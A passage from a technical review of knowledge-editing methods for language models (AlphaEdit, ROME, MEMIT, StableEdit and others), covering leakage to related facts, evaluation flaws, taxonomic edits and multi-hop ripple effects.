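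AlphaEdit, introduced by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to avoid the trade-off by restricting the directions in which an edit may act. Its designers collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys don't use, known as the null space. A matrix $P$ projects every edit onto those directions, so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ and the values of the preserved facts don't move. The full update is

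$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries not to disturb. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

In the two-dimensional example, we can protect the neighbour with $P = I - k'k'^\top$. This turns the edited key $(1, 0)$ into $(0.64, -0.48)$. Dividing by 0.64 restores the edit to full strength, so the change to the matrix becomes $r\,(1, -0.75)$. (AlphaEdit's penalty on size, left out here, would make the edit fall somewhat short.) The neighbour now gets $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. Other keys are less lucky:

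| Key | Share of the edit, plain | Share of the edit, projected |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), the protected neighbour | 60% | 0% |
| (0, 1), an unprotected subject | 0% | −75% |
| (0.6, −0.8), another unprotected subject | 60% | 120% |

The projected change is also 25% larger. If $c$ is the similarity between two keys of length 1, protecting one while editing the other multiplies the size of the change by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At a similarity of 0.95, the change has to be about three times as large, and if the keys are identical, no edit is possible. In two dimensions, protecting a second subject as well would make any edit impossible.

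Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 facts use nearly all of them to some degree. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if the preserved keys barely use it (if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01). The protection is therefore only approximate for the sampled facts, and it doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the share of similar subjects for which the model ranked the true answer above the new one still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy didn't fall on zsRE, which tests unrelated questions. As in the 2021 experiments, testing on unrelated questions missed damage closer to the edit.

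### Similar keys and related facts

These formulas use only the similarity between keys, and contain no information about which claims follow from which. Suppose a developer edits a model to accept that vipers are vertebrates, and that the keys for "adder" and "earthworm" both overlap with the key for "viper" by 60%. The edit then leaks equally to both. The leak to "adder" is helpful, because an adder is a kind of viper and so must also be a vertebrate. But the leak to "earthworm" pushes the model toward calling earthworms vertebrates. The developer could prevent this by adding the key for "earthworm" to $K_0$, but would first have to work out that the edit should apply to adders and not to earthworms.

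An edit is harder to contain when the other claims are about the same subject. GPT-type models process text from left to right, so the rest of the sentence can't affect the computation at the last token of the subject's name. If the preceding text is the same, "A viper has a brain" and "A viper is venomous" therefore produce the same key at "viper", and the edit applies in full to both. Projection can't help, because protecting that key would block the edit itself. Containment then depends on whether the new value $v_*$ happens to leave the other facts readable by later layers.

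Overwriting a single fact in a model often changes its other answers too. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". The edited model then named his club as Shanghai Shenhua. Before the edit, it had named FC Barcelona. The new answer is a reasonable guess about a native speaker of Chinese, but the edit doesn't imply it.

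To measure the problem, Liu and colleagues added other facts about each edited subject to CounterFact and checked whether the model still gave the original answer a higher probability than the newly inserted word. After ROME edits, it did for only 41.1% of these facts on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama 2 7B. ROME scored much higher on CounterFact's original prompts about other subjects, with 76.0% on GPT-2 XL.

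The paper's own method, RETS, edits a later layer at the last token of the prompt, after the model has read both the subject and the relation. On GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of same-subject facts preserved to 78.5%. But success on paraphrases fell from 96.4% to 71.5%, and the score for other subjects fell from 76.0% to 68.6%. Without an extra constraint to keep subjects apart, the score for other subjects was only 35.1%. Moving the edit thus reduced leakage between facts about the same subject but increased leakage between subjects.

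Keys can also be too different for one edit to cover two phrasings of the same fact. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Wei, Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023). They used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that the relation between two cities, such as Lyon and Manila, is "twin city". The edits nearly always worked, but when asked for the twin of a city such as Lyon, the edited model preferred the new answer only 27.9% of the time, compared with about 22% for the unedited model.

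### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT both assume that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit at that layer worked.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 changed them easily. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

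Those percentages need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation in scores therefore probably comes from the last layer doing badly, which leaves little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models. When they designed a version of the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing had some predictive value, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

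A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may add a signal strong enough to override the old fact, which could remain elsewhere in the model. This hardly matters to a developer correcting which team a player is on, but it does matter to one trying to remove dangerous knowledge.

If an edit doesn't have to target the place where a fact is stored, ordinary fine-tuning might work just as well. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) changes the usual procedure by training GPT-J only on the answer, not the prompt, and by adding other examples to the training data. For each of 10,000 CounterFact edits, these examples include 15 versions of the prompt with random text in front and 20 facts that should stay the same.

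The resulting model scored 86.5 on a combined measure of success on the target, success on paraphrases and preservation of similar subjects, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT. The unedited facts accounted for most of the improvement in containment. They raised the share of similar subjects for which the true answer stayed ahead from 38.0% to 72.0%. Training only layers 3 to 5 raised it further to 80.2%, so choosing which layers to train helps here too, even though tracing individual facts may not.

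Fine-tuning scored 83.1 on single edits to GPT-2 XL, below ROME's 89.2. After 10,000 edits by fine-tuning, GPT-J also produced very repetitive text, and its fluency score fell from 622 to 352. Including some ordinary Wikipedia text in the training brought fluency back up to 609 but lowered the combined score slightly, to 84.8.

### Scoring edits under realistic conditions

Nearly all these success rates come from tests that overstate how well an edited model works for users. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four reasons.

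- The test prompt is usually identical to the prompt used for the edit, with no instructions or other text around it.
- The test feeds the model the correct answer as it goes, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the answer is "Horacio Coppola". If the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test puts in the right word before checking "Coppola".
- The test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything wrong that the model would have written next.
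- The score counts matching tokens, which gives partial credit for wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. They edited only answers that a model had got wrong, one at a time, starting each time from the original weights. They then gave the same edited models a conventional test and a realistic one. In the realistic test, the prompt included added instructions, the model wrote freely until it stopped, and another language model judged its answer. The table shows the percentage of successful edits under the conventional test, then under the realistic one. GRACE and WISE store new facts in added memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

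| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 → 61.1 | 100 → 56.2 | 100 → 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | not tested |
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

Under realistic testing, edits to Llama 2 succeed 38.5% of the time on average, compared with around 96% in earlier papers. Teacher forcing and cutting the output short did the most to inflate the old scores. The new questions aren't the main cause of the drop, because success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. GRACE and WISE fell the most, mainly because their models often gave the right answer and then added false information. A user would still be reading a wrong answer,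 even if such an edit could be called a partial success.

Overwriting even a single fact is therefore less reliable than the formulas suggest. They guarantee a new value at one layer for one key, but the model may still write the wrong sentence when the words around the subject change. It is even less certain to draw further conclusions from the new fact or, as Slocum and colleagues' tests of AlphaEdit show, to believe it deeply. In Yang and colleagues' tests, single edits did little harm to unrelated answers, but when they made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

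### Thousands of edits in a row

Small unintended changes to other facts add up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, made one at a time. The score for similar subjects declined steadily, and the model forgot some of the facts inserted earlier, though only about a third as many as with ROME.

AlphaEdit was meant to solve this problem, and it partly does. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates as Fang and colleagues at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded, followed by the percentage of prompts about similar subjects where the true answer remained more probable than the one introduced by the edit.

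| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |

CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model choosing at random would score 50% on both measures. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to that. They had lost the ability to tell the two answers apart, rather than kept half of their edits. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is strange, since a layer that had simply run out of room shouldn't recover after receiving another 5,000 facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

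Other abilities also declined. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. From about 5,000 edits, the model became worse at deciding which requests to refuse. After only 2,000 edits, the text it wrote was often incoherent, although the probability-based scores still looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the editing or a bug in the published code was the cause.

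AlphaEdit doesn't work well on every model either. On Qwen2.5 3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score for similar subjects fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma 2 2B, 45.3% succeeded, possibly because Gemma rescales the output of its MLP layers, while the method assumes that a change in the value passes through unchanged. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the set-up may have been at fault, because Phi-3 scored close to chance even before editing.

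The best results on long sequences in 2026 come from methods that normalise each edit using statistics from all the edits before it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, analysed this technique, which they call lifelong normalization, and used it in a method named StableEdit. For each new fact, the editor computes a gradient $g$, which shows how the layer's output should change. It then subtracts the running mean $m$ of these gradients and divides by their running standard deviation $\sigma$:

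$$\tilde{g} = \frac{g - m}{\sigma}$$

StableEdit uses a fuller form of normalisation that also removes correlations between dimensions. It turns the normalised gradients into a weight change by least squares, with a penalty on large changes.

Subtracting the mean removes the shift that all the edits share, which would otherwise accumulate over thousands of edits and move the model away from its original state. The rest of each edit is mostly specific to its fact, so changes for unrelated facts point in nearly perpendicular directions and interfere less. Ma and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions, chiefly that the statistics stabilize as editing proceeds, and their measurements on GPT-J agreed. Early edits also helped later ones by giving the editor better estimates of the mean and spread.

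After 20,000 zsRE edits to Mistral 7B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored zero on every measure, while StableEdit scored 87.4% on the edited facts and 82.9% on their paraphrases. AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3 8B, scoring 86.1% on zsRE but only 6.4% on FEVER. After 500,000 edits with StableEdit, Llama 3 still recalled 72.4% of the edited facts. In shorter runs of up to 30,000 edits, the model's general language abilities stayed close to their original level.

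Ma and colleagues also ran StableEdit on Mistral without normalization, and the edits were too weak to change anything. Success on a dataset called WikiBigEdit was 78.9% with normalization and 39.1% without it, the same as for the unedited model. The other scores were also almost identical to the unedited model's. Ma and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but normalization mattered here because it made the edits strong enough to take effect. The experiment provides little evidence about whether normalization prevents damage.

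Containment is also harder to judge from these results than success. After 500,000 edits to Mistral, the score on unrelated questions rose from 41.6% to 56.5%. The edits may have taught the model something useful, such as the expected form of an answer, but a rise that large means many answers changed that should have stayed the same. Because these questions cover unrelated knowledge, they also don't test whether changing Messi's native language would still lead the model to place him at a club in Shanghai.

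## What happens when a thing is moved to another category?

A taxonomic edit moves a thing into another category and should change many of the model's beliefs at once. By contrast, an edit to Messi's native language should leave nearly everything else the model believes about him the same. In a taxonomic edit, the developer supplies one sentence, such as "A Labrador is a kind of cat", and the model has to infer which of its other beliefs about Labradors depended on their being dogs. It can change too few beliefs or too many.

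| Property of a Labrador | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It barks | Changes: it meows | Dogs bark and cats don't |
| Its young are puppies | Changes: they are kittens | Only dogs have puppies |
| It has fur | Stays | Dogs and cats both have fur |
| It has four legs | Stays | So do cats |
| Its name comes from a region of Canada | Stays | The name never depended on the category |
| Its coat is black, yellow or chocolate | Stays | The colours belong to the breed |
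| It weighs about 30 kg | Undecided | The weight belongs to the breed, but house cats are far smaller |
| It often works as a guide dog | Undecided | The breed suits the work, perhaps only because it is a dog |

Reclassifying a thing can leave all its properties unchanged. When astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006, its size and orbit stayed the same. In this section's edits, moving a thing to another category means that it takes on the nature of that category.

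### Birds that don't fly

Some properties of a category don't pass to all its members. Birds fly, but penguins don't. Inheritance is therefore looser than strict entailment. Once we accept that vipers are vertebrates, we can conclude that they have brains, whatever else we learn about them. "Birds fly" only describes what is normal, so a model that learns that a trout is a bird can reasonably conclude that trout fly, but should drop that conclusion if it then learns that a trout is a penguin. In terms of probability, $P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird})$ is high and $P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird, penguin})$ is close to zero.

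*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a longer chain of this kind: animals don't fly, birds are animals that do, and ostriches are birds that don't. The most specific category determines whether to expect an animal to fly. After an edit that turns trout into birds, a model should assign a higher probability to trout having feathers than to trout flying, because some birds don't fly.

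People also treat inheritance as a matter of degree. The psychologist Steven Sloman found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) found the same tendency in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It asked them questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", using an invented word so that the models couldn't rely on stored facts. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 79% to 90% of the answers matched the real categories. But the models also leaned further toward "yes" when the two things were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 between this leaning and a similarity measure based on human judgments.

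### The TAXI test

In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) built a benchmark for taxonomic edits and tested it on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They wrote the data by hand, covering 41 categories in six groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments). Each category has four subjects, two common and two rare. The dogs, for example, are the Labrador, Chihuahua, Pekingese and Bichon Frise. The researchers moved each subject into every other category in its group, so a cobra could become a dog but not a trumpet. This produced 976 edits.

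Each edit stated only the new category. The researchers tested the model on 183 properties with multiple-choice questions. After the edit "A Siamese is a kind of dog", for example, the model had to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" with "bark", "chirp", "meow" or "moo". The option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The wrong options included the answer for the old category.

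If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the properties listed for the old and new categories, the properties in $P_{\text{new}}$ but not in $P_{\text{old}}$ should change, and those in both should stay the same. Powell and colleagues call the scores on these two sets consistency and invariance. They compared fine-tuning, ROME and a prompt that began "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

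| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| All properties | 24 | 31 | 48 | 55 | 87 |

Random guessing would score about 25%. The unedited model scored 14% on properties that should change because it usually picked the old category's answer, which was correct before the edit. ROME tripled that score. After fine-tuning, the model almost always named the new category, but it scored no better than chance on the changed properties. Fine-tuning may have weakened the old answers without replacing them with the right ones.

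ROME's 43% includes failed edits, where the model did not accept the new category. Assuming those edits left the model's answers unchanged, ROME scored about 51% when the model accepted the new category. The model still got about half of the inherited properties wrong. That is a larger share than in the 2021 LeapOfThought experiments, though those questions had only two possible answers.

The scores for properties that should stay the same are less informative. The unedited model already got 78% of them right, so an editor that did nothing would score well. Of these properties, TAXI tests only those that the two categories share. It has no questions about a Labrador's name or coat colour, so it can't show whether an edit preserves what is particular to the breed.

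The human scores come from 19 people who each answered 100 questions. They agreed with the answer key 86.8% of the time, and the best got 95 right. However, they had instructions with an explicit rule that a thing takes on the properties of its imagined category, so a parrot that becomes a fish has scales and swims. Llama 2 got no such instruction, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Llama 2 is also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would very likely do much better with the same prompt.

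Powell and colleagues also report that rare subjects are easier to edit than common ones. The difference was small: 45% for rare subjects against 40% for common ones with ROME, and 48% against 47% with the prompt.

Under the answer key, a thing moved to a new category gains all of that category's properties. All four of TAXI's birds can fly, so anything that becomes a bird should be able to fly too. Rodriguez and colleagues criticise this assumption because their results suggest that a model passes on properties more readily to things that resemble the new category. Some of the property lists are also incomplete. Having claws and eating meat are listed for cats but not for dogs, so a Labrador that becomes a cat is counted as gaining claws, which dogs already have. These flaws probably don't explain most of the errors, because a question about whether a dog barks or moos leaves little room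 for doubt.

### Tests since TAXI

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether editing the weights of a model from 2025 or 2026 to change a thing's category also changes the properties that thing inherits. Newer work covers parts of the problem. For example, *DERELAB* (2026) tests inheritance with exceptions, but it supplies the facts in conversation instead of editing the model's weights.

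*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) edited the definitions of 452 concepts in four older models, the newest being Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. If a model is edited to give "school" the definition of software, it should stop classifying Eton as a school and start classifying computer programs as schools. When the old and new definitions came from related concepts, Llama 2 gave the new definition 99.7% of the time after ROME edits, but it excluded the old members only 40.7% of the time and accepted the new ones only 19.5% of the time.

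These two scores have to be read together, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would score 0% on excluding old members and 100% on accepting new ones, for a total of 100. The highest total for any weight edit on any of the four models was 102, so no edit did noticeably better than a model that always gives the same answer.

Two other benchmarks change a category instead of an individual member. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) edited facts at different levels of a hierarchy using MEND. In biology, at the smallest training size, accuracy was 42.1% at the bottom level, 32.7% in the middle and 35.2% at the top. Edits at the top spread downward more than edits at the bottom spread upward. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changed general rules, including what is true of a class of drugs, and then asked about particular cases. On a mix of medical, legal and historical rules, GRACE,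 again with Llama 2 7B, scored 94.0% on the rules but 2.2% on the cases.

The closest recent work on newer models is by Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Two of their four models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, date from 2025. They changed activations, so their edits last only while the model processes a prompt. For each category $c$, they estimated a direction $v_c$ that its members' activations have in common. To move an animal from $c$ to $c'$, they replaced its activation vector $h$ at every layer with

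$$h + \beta\,\lVert h \rVert\,(v_{c'} - v_c)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. They then asked about the next category up, for which they had made no separate change. Moving a primate to the rodents should leave it a mammal, for example, while moving it to a group of birds should not. The table gives success rates on about 50 organisms per model.

| Model | Lower category changes, higher should stay | Lower category changes, higher should change too |
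|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% lower, 65% higher | 61% lower, 89% higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% lower, 96% higher | 84% lower, 98% higher |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% lower, 96% higher | 47% lower, 92% higher |
| Qwen3 14B | 82% lower, 76% higher | 2% lower, 80% higher |

Llama 3.1 8B did well on every measure, though the new category only had to become more probable than the old one for a change to count as a success. Oddly, in Qwen3 14B the higher category changed 80% of the time even though the lower one almost never did, so the model can't have inferred the higher category from the lower one. The edit may have pushed the animal toward birds in general. Sakata and colleagues didn't ask whether the animal had feathers, so their results don't show whether it inherited the properties of its new category.

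### Association or a changed representation?

ROME improved the TAXI scores without any information about the properties. This may be because its optimiser looks for a vector at "Labrador" that makes the model continue with "cat". If that vector includes the model's own feature for cats, the model would also associate Labradors with meowing and kittens, just as the "Michael Jordan" feature brought in basketball.

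ROME is also at a disadvantage on this task because it includes a constraint against turning the subject into something else, which is what a taxonomic edit is meant to do. Powell and colleagues mostly used the default settings, so this constraint may be one reason only 78% of ROME's edits succeeded.

The improved scores could come from word association alone, with "Labrador" now calling up "cat" and "cat" calling up "meows". Or the edit could have changed how the model represents Labradors, so that it treats them as cats wherever the category matters. TAXI can't distinguish between these explanations, because the right option is usually the one most strongly associated with the new category's name.

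Harder questions could test whether the model uses the new category or only word associations. Some could offer a wrong answer that is strongly associated with the new category. If a Labrador becomes a bee, it should have six legs and not petals, though bees and petals often appear together in text. Another test would move a trout to the penguins and ask whether it flies, because associating birds with flight would lead to the wrong answer. If a Labrador is moved to the cats, researchers could also tell the edited model that cats are daxable and then ask whether Labradors are. Training can't have tied an invented word to cats, so the model would have to use the new category. A control question should pair Labradors with a different invented property, to catch a model that says "yes" to anything about cats.

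The existing evidence is mixed. After ROME edits, Llama 2 correctly answered reversed questions such as "One type of cat is a" only 10% of the time, so the edit rarely made the model list Labradors as cats. But other kinds of facts also often fail to work in reverse, so the edit may still have changed how the model represents Labradors themselves. With the prompt, the model answered 100% of the reversed questions correctly, but Powell and colleagues suspect this was only because the prompt had just mentioned the subject's name.

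*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) removes old associations by using only invented categories and properties. In its hardest test, the model learns only which larger category a new category belongs to, and has to infer the rest. Models still found this difficult after fine-tuning, and supplying the information in the prompt barely helped. Models may therefore rely heavily on familiar associations when they seem to infer that a category inherits properties.

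But models can also form categories that the training text never names. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things and arranged them in a tree, so that things on the same branch shared more properties. They trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentences that stated only the properties. When the models learned a new property of one thing, they extended it more strongly to its nearest relative than to things on other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. In OLMo 2 1B, the researchers could reconstruct the entire tree from the similarity of the activations.

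If real categories form in this way, a model's representation of Labradors reflects everything it has read about them barking, fetching and having puppies. One sentence about cats has to outweigh all of that. When Sobotka and colleagues retrained models on a different grouping of the same eight invented things, the old grouping faded, but the new one was weaker than in models that had never learned the old one. But a few examples in the prompt were enough to override the learned grouping in two models with about a billion parameters. With the same amount of training data, larger models extended properties along the category tree less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they memorised each fact separately. It is unclear how far these results from eight invented things apply to real animals.

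Association and representation may also be hard to separate inside a model. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. They copied it from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected from the categories. The answer changed as expected 80% to 85% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 63% to 67% on pairs where similarity suggested the wrong answer, such as birds and bees. The same activations seem to carry both category and resemblance. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how an edit changes these activations, which would be a more direct test than any multiple-choice question.

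A developer can try to help the model by adding related edits. Niu and colleagues added three or five edits about members of the new category to each MEMIT edit on Llama 2 7B. This improved the model's answers about which things belonged to the edited concept, but slightly worsened its answers about whether two concepts shared a higher category.

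## Why do the consequences of an edited fact often fail to follow?

An edit supplies one new fact, and the model has to infer the consequences. It can reason step by step in writing before it answers, or it can answer immediately and do the whole inference inside the network. Edited models usually do worse when they answer immediately. They may state the new fact correctly when asked directly, yet store it in a layer or form that the next step of the inference can't use. Written reasoning partly avoids this problem, but how much it helps depends heavily on the editing method.

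### One edit and what should follow

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that still names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. If a developer edits the answer to Rishi Sunak, several other answers should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six types of test, five of which apply to the Sunak edit.

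| Question after the edit | Correct answer | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Rishi Sunak | Subject aliasing |
| Which country is Rishi Sunak prime minister of? | The United Kingdom | Logical generalization |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Akshata Murty | Compositionality I |
| Who is prime minister of the country where the University of Glasgow is? | Rishi Sunak | Compositionality II |
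| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | Relation specificity |

The sixth type, preservation, concerns questions with several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, the model should still list Tyka Nelson as his sibling.

The spouse question and the Glasgow question both take two steps, linked by an entity that the question doesn't name, called the bridge. In the spouse question, the edited fact is the first step. The model has to get from the United Kingdom to Sunak, who is the bridge, and then recall something it already knew about him. In the Glasgow question, the bridge is the United Kingdom, and the edited fact is the second step, so the answer is the name that the edit inserted.

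The question about Sunak's country reverses the edited relation. ROME edits rarely worked in reverse in the twin-city and category experiments described earlier, probably because a reversed question, such as the one about Sunak, produces a different key from the one edited. RippleEdits includes reversed relations, such as siblings, but combines them with other logical rules in a single score.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

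RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits to facts from the database Wikidata, with about 19 to 27 test questions each. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. A wrong answer therefore usually means that the model had the facts it needed but failed to connect them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent, random and popular facts.

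| Type of test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I (spouse question) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II (Glasgow question) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Across all the models, weight edits averaged 38% to 66%, but the easier tests raise these averages. For example, MEMIT averaged 58.0% on recent facts with GPT-2 XL. It scored 100% on preservation and 92.9% on aliases, but only 21.8% on logical generalization.

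Aliases were easy in every setting, with scores of at least 86.8%, though this may be partly because failed edits were excluded. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted every edit, including failed ones, and applied the edits in successive batches of ten. Under those conditions, ROME scored only 58.2% on aliases with Llama 3 8B.

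Facts about popular subjects were harder to update consistently, perhaps because more depends on them. On logical generalization, ROME edits to GPT-J scored 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. In samples of 200 ROME failures, the model gave its original answer only 20% to 27% of the time. Otherwise it said something like "unknown" or named an unrelated person or thing.

MQuAKE focuses on questions that need two to four steps. Zhong and colleagues took chains of facts from Wikidata, kept only those in which GPT-J knew every fact, and changed one or more facts in each chain. In one case they made James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moved the University of Glasgow to Beijing. They then asked the model where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered. The benchmark has 9,218 invented cases and 1,868 based on real changes, such as new heads of government.

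The researchers asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions that GPT-J answered correctly, both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned in text first. For the unedited model, the old answer counts as correct.

| Method | Invented facts: at once | Invented facts: reasoning | Real changes: at once | Real changes: reasoning |
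|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

For the real changes, MEND, ROME and MEMIT each inserted at least 99% of the facts. After ROME edits, GPT-J could nearly always name the new officeholder, but it almost never used that name to answer a further question immediately.

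The original data had a serious flaw. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that edits from some cases changed the right answers to 998 others in the 3,000-case subset most researchers used. The flaw matters when a method holds all the edits at once, but not when researchers test each case separately, as in the table. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024.

### How a model answers two-step questions at once

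Suppose a model has to complete "The spouse of the prime minister of the United Kingdom is" without writing anything first. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied phrases like this in six unedited models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results suggest the following sequence.

1. In the early layers, at the word "Kingdom", the model recalls the bridge, Rishi Sunak.
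2. Attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. In later layers, the model recalls who is married to Sunak.

To find the bridge, the researchers copied the activations at the end of the first description into another prompt that leads the model to name whatever the activations represent. The model named the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the original question correctly.

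A model runs its layers in a fixed order. If it retrieves Sunak only after the layers that could retrieve his spouse, it can't return to those layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared in a readable form at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The difference was smaller in the other models, and in two of the six the bridge appeared slightly later when the model answered correctly.

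Biran and colleagues also tested the idea by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue, which gave it a second chance to look up the next fact. They tried many combinations of layers, and at least one produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases that a model had got wrong. This figure is an upper limit because a case counted if any combination worked.

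Written reasoning helps in a similar way. Once the model has written "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", the name enters the first layer like any other word, and the model can use all its layers to look up his spouse. This probably also explains why a new fact is easier to use when it is in the prompt. On similar questions about recent facts, LLaMA 7B scored 47.8% after ROME edits but 74.8% when Cohen and colleagues instead began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

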